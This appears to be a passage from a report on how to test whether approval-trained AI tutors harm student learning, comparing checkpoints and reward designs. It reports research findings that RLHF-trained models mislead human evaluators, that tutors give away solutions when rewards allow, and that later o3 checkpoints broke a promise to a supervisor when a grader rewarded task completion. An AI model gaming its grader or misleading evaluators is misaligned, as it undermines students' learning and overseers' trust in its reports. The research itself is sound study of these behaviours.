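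Other trials, such as the one by Chung and colleagues in Taipei, compare a trained system with an untrained one, so they show the effect of optimising but not of choosing one goal over another. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) compares learned and random choices of feedback in an online tutor. In biology, students got 68% of their second attempts right with learned feedback and 59% with random feedback, based on over 30,000 sessions for each. The share of successful sessions differed less, at 71% with learned feedback and 68% with random feedback. In physics, that share was about one percentage point higher with learned feedback, which could be due to chance. The advantage was largest straight after the feedback, and these measures don't show what students could do later without the tutor.

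Effects can also differ between students. *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task* (2023) found in two studies that students with the lowest initial scores benefited most from a trained tutor. A trial of training signals should therefore preregister a comparison of weaker and stronger students and report results for each group separately.

### Comparing saved versions of a model

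Comparing checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, is cheaper than training different models for a trial. Researchers could randomly assign students to an early, middle or late checkpoint. If students who get later checkpoints give more approval and learn less, the training probably contributed to both.

Wen and colleagues made a short comparison of this kind in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), testing a model before and after training on human ratings. They recruited 35 people to judge answers to questions about a passage, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge computer programs. The evaluators didn't know which version had produced an answer. They approved of the trained model's work more often, although it was correct no more often, and they made more mistakes in judging it. More convincing wrong answers could explain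 this even if the evaluators' skills and tastes never changed.

Checkpoints can differ in more than how closely they follow the reward. A later one may know more, write longer replies or make fewer mistakes. Any of these could change what students learn, so comparing checkpoints gives weaker evidence than comparing models trained for the same length of time on different signals.

### Looking where reward and learning conflict

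Researchers can learn more from checkpoints by looking at lessons where the reward conflicts with the student's interests. Suppose that in algebra, students prefer full answers but learn more from hints, while in history they prefer explanations and also learn more from them. Training on approval should make full answers more common in algebra and harm learning mainly there, whereas a general decline in the model's quality should harm learning in both subjects. If students' skills fall in algebra but hold steady in history, the reward becomes a more likely cause.

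The reward may also be similar for good and bad teaching. Macina and colleagues trained several versions of their smallest tutor, each with one part of the method removed. The full method penalised tutors for factual mistakes and for handing over the solution. Without those penalties, the tutor gave away the solution in 61% of conversations instead of 31%, and the simulated student's gain was 0.23 instead of 0.25.

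The simulated student did almost equally well whether the tutor taught or gave away answers, so the reward did not push the tutor to stop giving them away. A developer who saw only the student's gain would have missed the difference. Each version of the tutor came from a single training run, so some of the difference in behaviour may be due to chance. Real students might also have learned much less from copying than the language model did.

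### Testing what the model responds to

A tutor that gives hints because they help students may behave just like one that gives hints because a grader rewards them. Researchers can tell the two apart only by making what the grader rewards differ from what other people want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) does this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. It defines reward-seeking as how far a model's behaviour depends on what the model believes its grader rewards.

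They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty, while company leaders wanted the task finished. Both copies then got a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although they needed it to finish.

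| Share that broke the promise | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. This might have been because it had become better at learning from documents in general, so Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences about coding style. Across four saved versions and 14 sets of tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users or company leaders. When the documents contrasted the preferences of users and company leaders, without the grader, the result changed comparatively little across versions, which makes a general improvement in learning from documents a less likely explanation.

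The researchers also checked their method on three models they had trained, one to please a grader, one to please users and one to please company leaders. The method mostly identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model.

The evidence for reward-seeking in these versions of o3 is strong, but it comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively to get reliable results. If the same method found no reward-seeking in another model, that might only mean the documents had not worked.

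Researchers could adapt the experiment to tutoring. Documents would teach one copy of an assistant that its grader rewards students' approval while teachers want independence, and would teach another copy the reverse. If the first copy answered many more of Ines's questions in full than the second did, and the gap widened during training, the assistant's teaching would depend on what it expected the grader to reward.

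A gap of that kind would not show that any student had changed. Training could also have an effect without producing a gap. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can reliably do what earns a high reward without representing the reward at all. Approval training could therefore make an assistant give Ines too many answers even if documents about its grader did not change its behaviour.
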